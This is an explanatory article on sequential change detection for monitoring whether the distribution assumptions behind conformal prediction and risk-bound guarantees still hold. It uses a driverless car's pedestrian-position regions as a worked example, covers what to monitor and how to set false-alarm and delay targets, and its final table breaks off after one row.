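# Sequential change detection for the distribution assumptions behind statistical safety guarantees

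## What a calibration-based guarantee assumes and how a change breaks it

Sequential change detection is a branch of statistics for quickly noticing when the process behind a series of observations has changed, as the observations arrive one at a time. Statisticians developed it for factory inspection. Engineers now also use it to check whether a machine-learning component still operates under the conditions in which its developers tested it. This matters because many safety claims about such components are statistical. Developers measure errors on a sample of cases and use them to derive a bound on future errors. The derivation holds only if future cases come from the same probability distribution as the sample.

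Suppose a driverless car's perception component takes in camera images and outputs, for each pedestrian, a region of the road meant to contain the pedestrian's true position 90% of the time. The planner, the software that chooses the car's path, keeps the car out of these regions but lets it drive anywhere else. Its designers have allowed for a 10% miss rate, perhaps with extra braking distance, but not for 25%. If the miss rate rises that high, the planner will not detect the change, because the regions look the same as before. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a method for building regions of this kind for objects in images. It allows the same 10% miss rate for its boxes, and its tests include the street-scene datasets Cityscapes and BDD100k.

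### Split conformal prediction

The 90% guarantee usually comes from split conformal prediction, a method that can be applied to any trained model. For the pedestrian regions, it works as follows.

1. Train the position predictor on one body of data, then freeze it.
2. Collect n fresh cases, the calibration sample, in which a survey or a better sensor supplies the pedestrian's true position.
3. Give each case a nonconformity score, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Here the score is the distance in metres between predicted and true position.
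4. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, written ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The miscoverage level α is the share of misses the designers will tolerate, here 0.1.
5. For a new pedestrian, output every position whose score would not exceed the threshold. With distance as the score, that is a disc around the predicted position.

With n = 1,000, the rank k is 901. If the 901st smallest error in the calibration sample is 0.8 metres, every disc has a radius of 0.8 metres. If the score instead divided the distance by the model's estimate of its uncertainty, the discs would be wider for images where that estimate is higher, and the rest of the procedure would stay the same.

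The 90% guarantee comes from how the new case's score ranks among the calibration scores. The disc contains the true position exactly when the new score is at or below the threshold, which is the k-th smallest calibration score. The guarantee assumes that the n+1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. If no two scores tie, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the n+1 places in the ranking, so it is at or below the threshold with probability k/(n+1). This is at least 1−α because k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up. With nine calibration cases, for example, k is 9, the threshold is the largest of the nine scores, and a tenth score exceeds it with probability 1/10. With fewer than nine cases, no finite threshold can guarantee 90%, so the disc has to cover the whole road.

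The argument does not depend on how good the neural network is. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that even scores made of random noise give valid coverage, though the sets are too large to be useful. They also give an upper bound of 1−α + 1/(n+1) on coverage when there are no ties. A poor model therefore widens the prediction regions without invalidating the coverage. The guarantee can fail only if exchangeability fails. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) explains that exchangeability lets the model's performance on the calibration sample carry over to future cases.

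Developers can break the assumption themselves before the car leaves the factory. If a team trains two networks and keeps whichever had the smaller errors on the calibration sample, that network's errors on the sample will tend to be slightly smaller than its errors on new cases, so the new case and the calibration cases are no longer interchangeable.

### What one calibration sample delivers

The 90% coverage is an average over random draws of both the new case and the calibration sample. But a manufacturer draws only one calibration sample and ships one threshold. That threshold's long-run coverage on new cases is a fixed number that nobody knows exactly.

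The coverage of the shipped threshold has a known distribution, however. Let F(s) be the probability that a fresh score is at most s. The coverage is F evaluated at the k-th smallest calibration score. If the draws are independent and the score distribution is continuous, applying F to the scores gives uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and the k-th smallest of n such numbers follows the Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k. For α = 0.1, the mean coverage is about 0.90 at both n = 100 and n = 1,000, with standard deviations of about 0.03 and 0.01. By the same law, about one manufacturer in seven that calibrated on 100 cases would ship regions covering less than 87%. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024), a cell-biology paper, puts about 96% of the probability between 0.88 and 0.92 at n = 1,000. Angelopoulos and Bates call around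 1,000 cases sufficient for most purposes. Roboticists also use the law to decide how much data to gather for a new application, as *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) suggests.

A manufacturer can raise the threshold so that coverage reaches the target with a chosen confidence, rather than only on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows how to choose the rank. For n = 1,000, by the Beta law, using the 913th smallest score instead of the 901st gives 90% confidence that true coverage is at least 90%. The text also gives a much looser bound that needs no tables: the probability that coverage falls short of 1−α by Δ or more is at most exp(−2nΔ²). For a shortfall of 0.03 at n = 1,000, this bound is 0.17, while the Beta law gives well under 0.01.

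These statements about a single sample need stronger assumptions than the average guarantee does. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume independent draws from one distribution and note that exchangeability alone is not enough. In an extreme case, n+1 fixed scores are arranged in random order. The scores are exchangeable and the average guarantee holds, but the first n scores determine the last one, so coverage given the calibration sample is either 0 or 1.

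The spread also matters for monitoring the car. A threshold calibrated on 100 cases may have a true miss rate of 13% even when the distribution hasn't changed. A monitor that compares the observed miss rate with α would eventually report a distribution shift, when the excess misses actually come from random variation in the calibration sample.

Guarantees that bound a failure rate directly are also common, and they rest on an assumption similar to conformal prediction's. Suppose a developer runs a car through 2,000 test scenarios, sees it fail in 4% of them, and wants to claim a true failure rate below 7%. If the true rate were 7% or more, Hoeffding's inequality says the chance of seeing a rate of 4% or less would be at most exp(−2n × gap²), where n is the number of scenarios and the gap is the difference between the two rates. With n = 2,000 and a gap of 0.03, this bound is about 0.03. It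 requires the scenarios to be independent draws from one distribution, and the claim extends to the road only if the situations the car meets there are further draws from that distribution.

This condition is easy to overlook, as work on test flights shows. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) built an alarm that warns a pilot a quarter of a second before a manoeuvre becomes unsafe. They calibrated it on 50 unsafe flights from a simulator with randomised aircraft parameters, and used the same rank inequality to cap the share of unsafe flights that get no timely warning. Their formal setting assumes that the real aircraft is another draw from the simulator's distribution. The observed miss rate stayed under the cap over ten calibration sets and 500 test trajectories, which is good evidence that the mathematics and the code are right. But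 the test flights also came from the simulated model, so the experiment could not test whether the cap holds for an aircraft that the model fails to represent.

### How the distribution can change

P is the distribution of the calibration cases, and Q is the distribution that replaces it. Each case pairs an input, the camera image, with an outcome, the pedestrian's true position. Machine-learning writers call the outcome the label. Researchers usually classify changes from P to Q by which part of this pair they affect.

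Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome does not. In winter, for example, the car receives far more dark images than the calibration sample contained, though any given image still corresponds to the same range of true positions. This shift alone can break the guarantee, because coverage that averages 90% can still vary between conditions. Suppose the regions cover 93% of pedestrians by day and 63% after dark, and one calibration case in ten was dark. Average coverage is then 90%, but it drops to 78% if half the cases are dark, even if every sensor works properly. Designers can reduce this unevenness by calibrating separately for day and night, but they cannot eliminate it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for continuously varying inputs, a method that guarantees coverage for every individual input under every distribution must output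 uselessly large regions.

Under label shift, conversely, the mix of outcomes changes while the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. For example, a school opens beside the route and more pedestrians step out close to the car, but a pedestrian at any given spot looks the same on camera as before.

Concept shift changes the relation between inputs and outcomes, so the same input now goes with different outcomes. For example, if someone knocks the camera bracket and turns the camera sideways by one degree, every image still looks ordinary, but a pedestrian 30 metres ahead is now about half a metre from the position inferred from the image. That is a large error against a disc of 0.8 metres, and a monitor that used only the images could easily miss it.

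Real events rarely fit just one category. Snow darkens some images and brightens others, keeps people indoors, and makes those who do go out walk differently. Whether the guarantee survives depends on the score. The region covers the pedestrian when the score is at or below the old threshold, so coverage after the change is the probability of that event under Q. Some shifts don't break the guarantee. If positions close to the car are easier to estimate, the new school pushes coverage above 90%, and the only drawback is that the discs are wider than they need to be.

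Changes also differ in speed. The knock to the bracket is sudden, whereas dirt builds up on the lens over weeks. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) defines both cases precisely. For sudden change, it divides the stream into segments, each with a single distribution, and treats the number and locations of the breaks as unknown. For gradual change, it gives every observation its own distribution and adds up the total variation distances between neighbours. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A distance of 0.0001 from one pedestrian to the next is too small to notice, but over 5,000 pedestrians the total can reach 0.5, which is enough to ruin most guarantees.

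### The detection problem

The classical formulation assumes a single, sudden change. Observations follow P up to and including the change time ν and Q afterward; if nothing changes, ν is infinite. After each observation, the detector uses only the data so far to decide whether to wait or raise an alarm, and τ is the time of the alarm. A lens that slowly gathers dirt has no exact change time, so the model only approximates that case.

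A detector can fail by raising a false alarm or by raising the alarm late. In a false alarm, τ is no later than ν, and the car pulls over or calls a remote operator unnecessarily. An operator who has seen a dozen false alarms may stop taking them seriously. If the alarm comes after the change, the detection delay is τ − ν, the number of observations between the two. During that delay the planner relies on a guarantee that no longer holds, which probably leads to extra misses. Requiring more evidence before an alarm makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay. Every detector faces this trade-off, though some extract far more evidence from each observation than others.

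Ordinary significance tests are a poor fit because monitoring never stops. If an engineer tests each day's new data at the 5% level for 90 days and nothing changes, the probability of at least one false alarm is 99%, assuming the days are independent. Sequential methods account for this repeated testing.

Sequential change detection is older than machine learning. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart, on which an inspector plots each measurement from a production line and investigates when a point falls outside fixed limits. The basic chart judges each point by itself, so it responds quickly to large faults and slowly to small persistent ones. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, adds up the log-likelihood ratio between two hypotheses and stops when the sum crosses an upper or lower limit. Wald's test assumes that one hypothesis was true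 throughout, but a machine can work properly at first and fail later. In 1954 E. S. Page adapted the test to detect such changes with CUSUM, a cumulative sum that resets to zero whenever it would become negative. He judged such schemes by their average run length, the expected number of items an inspector samples before taking action. Medical statisticians later applied sequential tests to the death rates of individual doctors, and showed in 2003 that the tests could have drawn attention to the murderer Harold Shipman well before he was exposed. Since the 2000s, machine-learning researchers have run similar detectors on the error rates of deployed classifiers, under the name of concept drift detection. Liang and colleagues now use a detector within conformal prediction to determine which past cases still belong in the calibration sample.

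## Choosing which quantity to monitor

A change detector takes a stream of numbers, so engineers must decide which numbers to compute from each case. For the car, they could monitor the camera images, the perception model's confidence, the nonconformity scores or the misses. The images and confidence are available immediately, but computing the scores and misses requires the pedestrian's true position, which the car may learn late or never.

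### Inputs, confidence, scores and losses

An input monitor compares new images with those in the calibration sample. It usually works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent images internally. It needs no labels, so it can respond within a few frames. It is poor at detecting concept shift, such as that caused by the knock to the camera bracket, because the images look as ordinary as before.

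Input monitors also raise alarms over harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give an example with two classes whose points lie far apart. The share of one class drops from 70% to 30%, which an input monitor would soon detect, yet a classifier trained on the old mix still separates the classes well. Control systems can also keep working after a shift. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, found that a network balancing a pole on a cart often kept the pole upright even when different physical conditions made the cart move very differently than in training.

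The model's confidence is a summary of the input that takes little computation to monitor. Dirt on the lens may well raise the uncertainty that a position model reports. But the model computes its confidence from the image alone, so a tilted camera produces positions that are confident and wrong. And if the regions widen as the estimated uncertainty rises, the alarm may go off while coverage still holds. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, list several label-free warning signs, including confidence, and object that these carry no guarantee because they depend on correlations with error that don't hold everywhere.

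Nonconformity scores are calculated from the true outcome, so a tilted camera affects them as soon as true positions arrive. Coverage depends only on how often the score exceeds the threshold, so the scores contain all the information relevant to the 90% figure. They also contain much that is irrelevant to it. For example, if the threshold is 0.8 metres and errors grow from 0.2 to 0.4 metres, the score distribution changes but the guarantee still holds.

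Podkopaev and Ramdas tested whether a score monitor can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. They used a conformal test martingale, which bets on how each new score will rank among the earlier ones. Its accumulated winnings measure the evidence of change. In a simulated two-class problem, they raised the share of one class by five percentage points every 75 observations. The classifier's error rate never rose much above its original level when the share went from 10% to 45%, but it was substantially higher when the share went from 50% to 85%. The martingales behaved similarly in both settings, over 50 runs of each. In another test, every observation came from a harmful distribution, but the martingales did not grow at all because they compare the stream with its own past, not with the calibration sample.

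A loss monitor tracks only the loss that the guarantee covers. For the car, the loss is 1 when the true position falls outside the region and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss, or risk, is the miss rate. Engineers can also count safety violations such as near-collisions, which matter more but happen rarely. If a car has one near-collision per 10,000 kilometres and the rate rises tenfold, the next one is still 1,000 kilometres away on average.

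Even a loss monitor can miss harm to one group if gains in another offset it. Suppose one pedestrian in ten appears after dark, and coverage improves from 93% to 96% by day but falls from 63% to 36% at night. The overall miss rate stays at 10%, so there is no alarm unless the engineers track the night cases separately. Getting labels is a bigger obstacle. A car may measure a pedestrian's true position a second later, from closer range, but a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. If labels arrive 2,000 cases late, every alarm that depends on them is delayed by at least 2,000 cases.

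### Testing for harm instead of change

Statisticians treat an alarm as the rejection of a null hypothesis, a claim that stands until the evidence against it is strong enough. Most change detectors use the null hypothesis "nothing has changed", but a test for harmful shift uses "the risk is still below its limit". In such a test, an alarm is false whenever the risk is still below the limit, even if the data have changed.

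Podkopaev and Ramdas built a sequential test of this kind. It works for any bounded loss, as follows.

1. Choose a tolerance, the increase in risk that users would accept, for example five percentage points.
2. From a labelled sample gathered before deployment, compute an upper confidence bound U on the old risk.
3. After each new labelled case t, compute a lower confidence bound L_t on the running risk, the average expected loss over all cases since deployment began. This bound has to hold at every t simultaneously, so it is somewhat looser than a bound for one fixed sample size.
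4. Raise an alarm when L_t exceeds U plus the tolerance.

The false-alarm guarantee has a short proof. If the running risk has never exceeded the old risk plus the tolerance, an alarm can occur only if U is below the true old risk or some L_t is above the true running risk. The engineers choose the confidence levels so that the probabilities of these two errors add up to δ, the permitted probability of ever raising a false alarm. The proof assumes that the cases are independent, but they can have different distributions, so the guarantee also holds under gradual drift.

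For the car, engineers should measure the old miss rate on cases not used to set the threshold, because the threshold was chosen to make the miss rate near 10% on the calibration sample. With 1,000 held-out cases, the upper bound in Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured risk. With that margin, a measured miss rate of 10% and a tolerance of five points, L_t must exceed 17.5% to trigger the alarm. A car with a steady miss rate of 17% would exceed the tolerated 15% but probably never trigger it. More held-out data would narrow this gap.

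Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested the method on distorted images. They trained a small network on clean handwritten digits, then gave it clean or distorted digits in batches of 50, with a tolerance of ten points and 50 runs per condition. Only moving the digits within the frame was consistently harmful, although this distortion arguably looks the mildest to a person. The experiment closest to the car's regions used a photograph classifier that outputs a set of labels and misses the right one at most 10% of the time. With a tolerance of five points, only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently reduced coverage enough to trigger an alarm. An input monitor would probably have reacted to all three levels.

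The running risk is slow to reveal a failure in a system that has worked well for a long time. Suppose the miss rate is 10% up to the change time ν and 25% afterwards. The average since deployment passes 15% only after another ν/2 cases. If the bracket slips after 10,000 pedestrians, the null hypothesis remains true for 5,000 more, during which the car misses about 750 more pedestrians than it would have at the old rate. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas mention starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm when any test rejects. A 1971 result by Gary Lorden implies that the average run length is then at least 1/δ, but the probability of ever raising a false alarm is no longer capped. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also treats harmful shift as a change-detection problem, and the expected delay of its method depends inversely on how far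 the risk has risen.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the running average with the current risk, which is the expected loss of the next case given everything observed so far. The null hypothesis is that this risk never exceeds a fixed limit. The method tests this by betting on the bounded loss, and the cases need not be independent. It runs a separate test for each candidate threshold in parallel and keeps the set of thresholds not yet rejected. While the set is shrinking, more cautious settings may still work, but once it is empty, the model itself needs an update. The false-alarm guarantee holds for each threshold separately, so it doesn't protect an engineer who keeps switching to whichever threshold currently looks best.

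This only partly solves the problem of late changes. Timans and colleagues' delay bound still grows with the length of the healthy period, because evidence from that period offsets evidence of the change. A sliding window that drops old cases speeds up detection but makes false alarms more likely.

Timans and colleagues set both the risk limit and δ to 10% and ran each experiment 50 times. In one experiment, the share of foreign images in a stream of photographs rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. Another used a classifier trained on eleven years of satellite images of land use and monitored it over the next five, at 365 images per simulated year. Its miss rate dipped slightly in the second year and then climbed steeply. A third followed the wear of a naval gas turbine's compressor. On the satellite images, their test had the shortest delays of the methods that control false alarms.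 The plain running average of losses rejected some thresholds too early, as expected, because it has no confidence bound. This result isn't evidence against Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure, which does have a confidence bound.

### Substitutes for missing labels

Without labels, a monitor can detect harm only by assuming something about how the data change. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes label shift, which lets the monitor infer the mix of classes from the mix of classifier outputs, but this assumption fails for the tilted camera.

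Amoukou and colleagues make a weaker assumption. They train a second model to predict, from the input, how large the main model's error will be. These predictions were poor, explaining less than 30% of the variation in the true errors in their tabular tests, so the monitor uses them only to separate high-error cases from low-error ones. A case is flagged when its estimated error is above a cut-off. Amoukou and colleagues use labelled data to choose this cut-off together with one on the true error, requiring that at most 20% of flagged cases have a low true error. Among the pairs of cut-offs that meet this requirement, they choose the one that flags the most high-error cases. In deployment, the monitor tracks the share of cases that are flagged.

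The false-alarm guarantee requires that the share of cases flagged despite a low true error not rise above its level in the calibration data. Amoukou and colleagues found that this held in only about half of their test shifts, although the excess in the other half was often below one percentage point. Most of their experiments use a more sensitive version of the test. Rearranging its alarm condition shows that it checks whether the flagged share has risen above its calibration level by more than the margins for sampling error and tolerance. The true errors help only to choose the cut-offs. This version is in effect an input monitor with a well-chosen summary of the input, and it can miss the same failures as other input monitors. If the tilted camera ruins positions in images for which the second model predicts small errors, the flagged share does not change.

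Within that limit, the results are encouraging. Amoukou and colleagues took an image classifier that does badly on blond men and, around observation 4,990, switched the stream almost entirely to blond men. A monitor that averaged the estimated errors responded much later than one that averaged the true errors, whereas a monitor of the flagged share responded almost as early as its labelled counterpart. They then generated about 7,300 artificial shifts in four datasets on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. The flagged share caught 83% of the shifts that the same test would have caught with true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. The average estimated error caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

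The most realistic test used US census data. Amoukou and colleagues trained an income classifier for each state on 2014 data and monitored it on other states and later years, with the change at observation 3,300. Monitoring the flagged share detected just 48% of the harmful shifts, but only 2% of alarms were false. The alarm came at observation 3,727 on average, a delay of 427, though this average presumably leaves out the shifts that were never detected. Monitoring the average estimated error detected 1% of the harmful shifts, with the alarm at observation 4,945 on average.

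A few true labels can remove the need for an assumption about the error estimator. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use an auxiliary model to label the many cases that have no true label, and then correct for its mistakes:

estimated risk = (average loss on unlabelled cases, using predicted labels) + (average loss on labelled cases, using true labels) − (average loss on the same labelled cases, using predicted labels)

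Suppose the predicted labels give a miss rate of 12% on the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases they give 8%, but the true rate is 13%. Adding the difference as a correction gives an estimate of 12 + (13 − 8) = 17%. This estimate is correct on average however bad the auxiliary model is. A good auxiliary model makes it less noisy, so the lower bound on the running risk rises sooner after a harmful change. The method can also give the predicted labels less weight if they have been unhelpful, as long as it sets the weight using only past data.

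Zhang and colleagues gave the monitor one labelled and fifteen unlabelled cases per step. They set δ to 25%, which is loose for a safety application. In the first experiment they added increasing noise to photographs, so that the true risk passed its limit at step 600. The corrected monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only true labels raised one at about step 800. An unsupervised monitor, which used no true labels, never raised an alarm. In the second experiment a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200, and the risk passed its limit at step 280. The corrected monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only true labels raised one at about step 530.

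The predicted labels thus cut the delay by a fifth in one case and an eighth in the other. Better auxiliary models cut it more. With GPT-4.1 and an adaptive weight, the average alarm came at step 450. With the weakest auxiliary model and a fixed weight, it came at step 528, hardly earlier than with no predicted labels.

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee, which they describe as free of assumptions, makes none about the quality of the auxiliary model, but it does require the labelled and unlabelled cases at each step to come from the same distribution. A car gets true positions mostly for the pedestrians it passes at close range, who are the easiest to locate. A correction based on them would be of little use for distant pedestrians, and the guarantee would no longer hold. To keep it, the engineers would have to choose cases for labelling at random.

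### Why a score can only lose evidence

Each of these monitors reduces a case to a single score. The best detector that sees only the scores cannot beat the best detector that sees the full data, because the latter could compute the scores itself. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves a precise version of this in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, the average evidence for the new distribution Q over the old distribution P in one observation from Q. Scoring can lower D but never raise it, and D stays the same only if the score preserves the likelihood ratio between Q and P. A lower D means slower detection, since the best achievable delay for a required average run length A is roughly ln(A)/D.

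Suppose the sideways error of the predicted position, negative to the left and positive to the right, follows a normal distribution with mean zero and is measured in units of its standard deviation. A loose bracket that makes the camera shake might double the spread of the errors while their mean stays at zero. A bent bracket might move the mean by one unit without changing the spread. The table applies the formula with A = 10,000 to both changes, for monitors that keep different parts of the error.

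| What the monitor keeps | Delay if the spread doubles | Delay if the mean moves by one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Signed error | 11 | 18 |
| Size of the error, without its sign | 11 | 56 |
| Hit or miss, with 10% misses before the change | 28 | 85 |
| Side only, left or right | never | 36 |

The shaking camera leaves errors to the left and right equally common, so a monitor that records only the side of each error gets no evidence of the shaking, however long it runs. A test for a change in the mean has the same problem, since the mean hasn't moved. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas point out more generally that a monitor aimed at one feature of the distribution is not guaranteed to detect changes that leave that feature intact. The usual nonconformity score is a distance, which discards the direction of the error and so triples the delay in detecting the bent bracket.

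These delays assume a detector that knows both distributions, which nobody knows for raw images. Learning the likelihood ratio between two distributions of images may take more data than a simple score would need to detect the change. Some of the lost evidence is also unwanted because it concerns harmless changes. Engineers could reasonably run a score monitor for early warning and a loss monitor to decide whether the guarantee still holds.

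### Matching the quantity to the situation

| Situation | Quantity to monitor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labels arrive promptly and false alarms are costly | Losses, tested against a limit on the risk | Slower than scores; misses harm that averages out across conditions |
| Labels arrive promptly and early warning matters most | Nonconformity scores, with the direction of the error where it exists | Alarms at harmless changes |
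| Labels arrive for a small random share of cases | Losses from predicted labels, corrected with the true ones | Fails if the labelled cases are not a random selection |
| Labels arrive late | Inputs or estimated errors at first, losses once labels arrive | The early alarms do not establish harm |
| No labels, but the model's weak spots are known | Share of cases with a high estimated error | Misses changes in the relation between input and outcome |
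| No labels, and only the mix of classes can change | Classifier outputs | Invalid if the appearance of a class changes |
| No labels and no useful error estimate | Embeddings or confidence, as a prompt to collect labels | Misses changes in the relation between input and outcome; alarms at harmless ones |

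## Setting the false-alarm target and the delay it implies

Once engineers have chosen what to monitor, they have to decide how many false alarms they will accept. This decision limits how quickly any detector can respond to a real change. Statisticians usually express the target either as an average run length, which is the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed, or as the probability of a false alarm over the monitor's lifetime.

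### Average run length and lifetime probability

The average run length is A = E_∞[τ], the expected alarm time if the change never comes (ν = ∞). *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) calls 1/A the false-alarm rate. The lifetime false-alarm probability is δ = P_∞(τ < ∞), the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas point out that no detector can have both a finite A and a δ below one. If δ is 1%, the detector has a 99% chance of running forever without an alarm, so A, its average run length, is infinite. If A is finite, a false alarm is certain eventually. A lifetime target is therefore stricter than a target for A, and it lengthens the detection delay.

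Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend lifetime control where even one false alarm is unacceptable and run-length control where occasional false alarms are tolerable. For the car, a run-length target suits an alarm that a remote operator can check and clear within a minute, while a lifetime target suits one that withdraws the perception model from service. A lifetime target covers only one alarm, so if engineers restart the monitor after a false alarm, the new run needs its own share of δ.

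### Early false alarms

A large A does not rule out early false alarms. Suppose a detector tosses a coin at the start, raises an alarm on the first frame if it lands heads, and otherwise waits for frame 2,000,000. Its average run length is 1,000,000 frames, yet half of all cars get a false alarm immediately. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore adds a limit on early alarms to the run-length requirement:

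P_∞(τ ≤ m) ≤ m/A for every m.

With A = 1,000,000, this caps the chance of a false alarm in the first 36,000 frames at 3.6%.

A detector has this property if it raises an alarm when an e-detector reaches A. An e-detector is a running measure of evidence. If nothing has changed, its expected value at any stopping time (a rule for when to stop that uses only the data so far) is at most the expected stopping time. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves this in a few lines, roughly as follows.

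1. Stop at the alarm or at observation m, whichever comes earlier.
2. The expected stopping time is at most m, so the expected value of the e-detector when it stops is also at most m.
3. Whenever the alarm comes by observation m, that value is at least A. Its expected value is therefore at least A × P_∞(τ ≤ m).
4. So A × P_∞(τ ≤ m) ≤ m. Dividing by A gives the result.

In *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, Ramdas (2026) extends the inequality by replacing m with any stopping time σ, so the bound becomes E_∞[σ]/A. He also proves the converse, that every alarm rule satisfying this extended inequality is equivalent to some e-detector with a threshold.

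A chart that limits early false alarms can still fall short of the run-length target, so engineers who need both properties should check both. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) studies charts that test every observation at a fixed significance level. If that level is 1/A, the chance of a false alarm within m observations is at most m/A, even when the tests depend on one another. However, the guaranteed average run length is only about A/2.

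Early false alarms are less of a worry with the classical CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts detectors. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that their run lengths approximately follow an exponential distribution when A is large and nothing changes. The chance of a false alarm within m observations is then about 1 − exp(−m/A), so knowing A is enough to approximate this chance for any m.

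Even so, a long average run length can make false alarms seem rarer than they are. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) monitored the blood potassium of heart-attack patients. With A at about 180 measurements, the exponential formula implies a 28% chance of a false alarm within the first 60 for a patient whose level never changes. In practice, 39% of the patients who survived had an alarm by then. The paper concludes that survivors' potassium levels also change, though by less than those of patients who died. An imperfect model of the no-change data could also produce more alarms than the formula predicts.

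Engineers can also set a target for the probability of a false alarm over a fixed period, such as an eight-hour shift. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) describes this criterion as the largest probability of a false alarm in any m successive observations, given no alarm before them. A camera running at ten frames per second produces 288,000 frames per shift. If run lengths are exponential, keeping the probability per shift below 1% requires A to be about 29 million frames, or 800 hours.

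### Measuring the delay

The delay τ − ν depends on when the change comes and on the data before it, so a single figure needs a convention. Moshe Pollak's measure takes the average delay among runs with no alarm up to the change, and then the worst change time:

Pollak's delay = sup over ν of E_ν[τ − ν | τ > ν],

where E_ν is the expectation when the change comes at ν, and "sup" means the largest value or the limit of the largest values. The condition τ > ν leaves out runs in which the detector has already raised a false alarm, which would otherwise make it look fast.

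Gary Lorden's measure also assumes the worst possible data before the change:

Lorden's delay = sup over ν and over all pasts of E_ν[(τ − ν)⁺ | X₁, …, X_ν],

where X₁, …, X_ν are the observations up to the change and (τ − ν)⁺ is zero if the alarm came before it. Suppose the car's position errors happen to be unusually small for several minutes before the camera bracket slips. Some detectors would have built up evidence against a change and would need time to overcome it. Lorden's measure counts that delay in full, while Pollak's averages it with more typical cases. Pollak's delay is therefore never larger than Lorden's.

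### The shortest possible delay

For a run-length target, Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, give a lower bound due to Pollak and Tze Leung Lai. As A grows, no detector can have a Pollak delay much shorter than

ln(A)/D,

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence per observation.

The proof divides time into windows of d observations and looks for one in which a false alarm must be unlikely. Suppose nothing has changed and the chance of an alarm, given none so far, exceeds d/A in every window. Then the detector runs for fewer than A/d windows on average, which is fewer than A observations, and it misses its target. So in at least one window, the chance must be d/A or less.

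Suppose the change comes just before that window. A fast detector must raise an alarm there with high probability under Q, but the same alarm has probability at most d/A under P. For an event this unlikely under P to be likely under Q, the log-likelihood ratio must typically reach about ln(A/d), and d observations add only dD to it on average. So dD must be at least about ln(A/d), which for large A means d must be at least about ln(A)/D. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) uses an argument of this kind and extends the bound to cases where the old distribution is known only to belong to some class.

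In those situations, the false-alarm target has to hold for every distribution in the class, so the one closest to Q determines the worst-case delay. Suppose the engineers test whether the car's miss rate is at most 10%, and it rises to 12%. With A = 1,000,000 cases, the formula gives a worst-case delay of about 6,600 cases, because the old rate might have been exactly 10%. If they knew that the old rate was 5%, the delay would be about 370 cases.

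For a lifetime target, *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) proves that the delay must grow with the change time. There are about ν/d non-overlapping windows of d observations between ν and 2ν. If nothing changes, the probabilities of an alarm in each window add up to at most δ, so at least one window has an alarm probability of at most about δd/ν. A change just before that window is hard to detect quickly, for the same reason as before, and the delay is of order ln(ν/δ)/D. This holds even for a detector designed with full knowledge of P and Q.

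Liu and colleagues' proof gives a constant about four times too small. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas obtain the exact leading term, ln(ν)/D, for detectors that must catch late changes with high probability. They also prove the ln(A)/D bound for changes late in the stream, but only by adding the limit on early alarms. Without that limit, a detector could achieve short delays at some change times by raising frequent alarms around them.

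Under run-length control, the worst-case delay does not depend on when the change occurs. Lifetime control spreads a fixed false-alarm probability δ over an unlimited future, so the longer a system has worked well, the more evidence the detector needs to raise an alarm.

### Delays for a camera at ten frames per second

In this example, the car's monitor receives one normally distributed score per frame, at ten frames per second. The example treats frames as independent, although successive camera frames are not. A run-length target of A = 1,000,000 frames allows one false alarm per 27.8 hours of driving. If the mean score moves by s standard deviations, D is s²/2. D is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation and 0.005 for a shift of 0.1, so the smaller shift takes a hundred times as long to detect. The table applies the two formulas, with δ = 1% for the lifetime target.

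| Target and time of change | Shift of 1 standard deviation | Shift of 0.1 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1,000,000, at any time | 28 frames (2.8 seconds) | 2,760 frames (4.6 minutes) |
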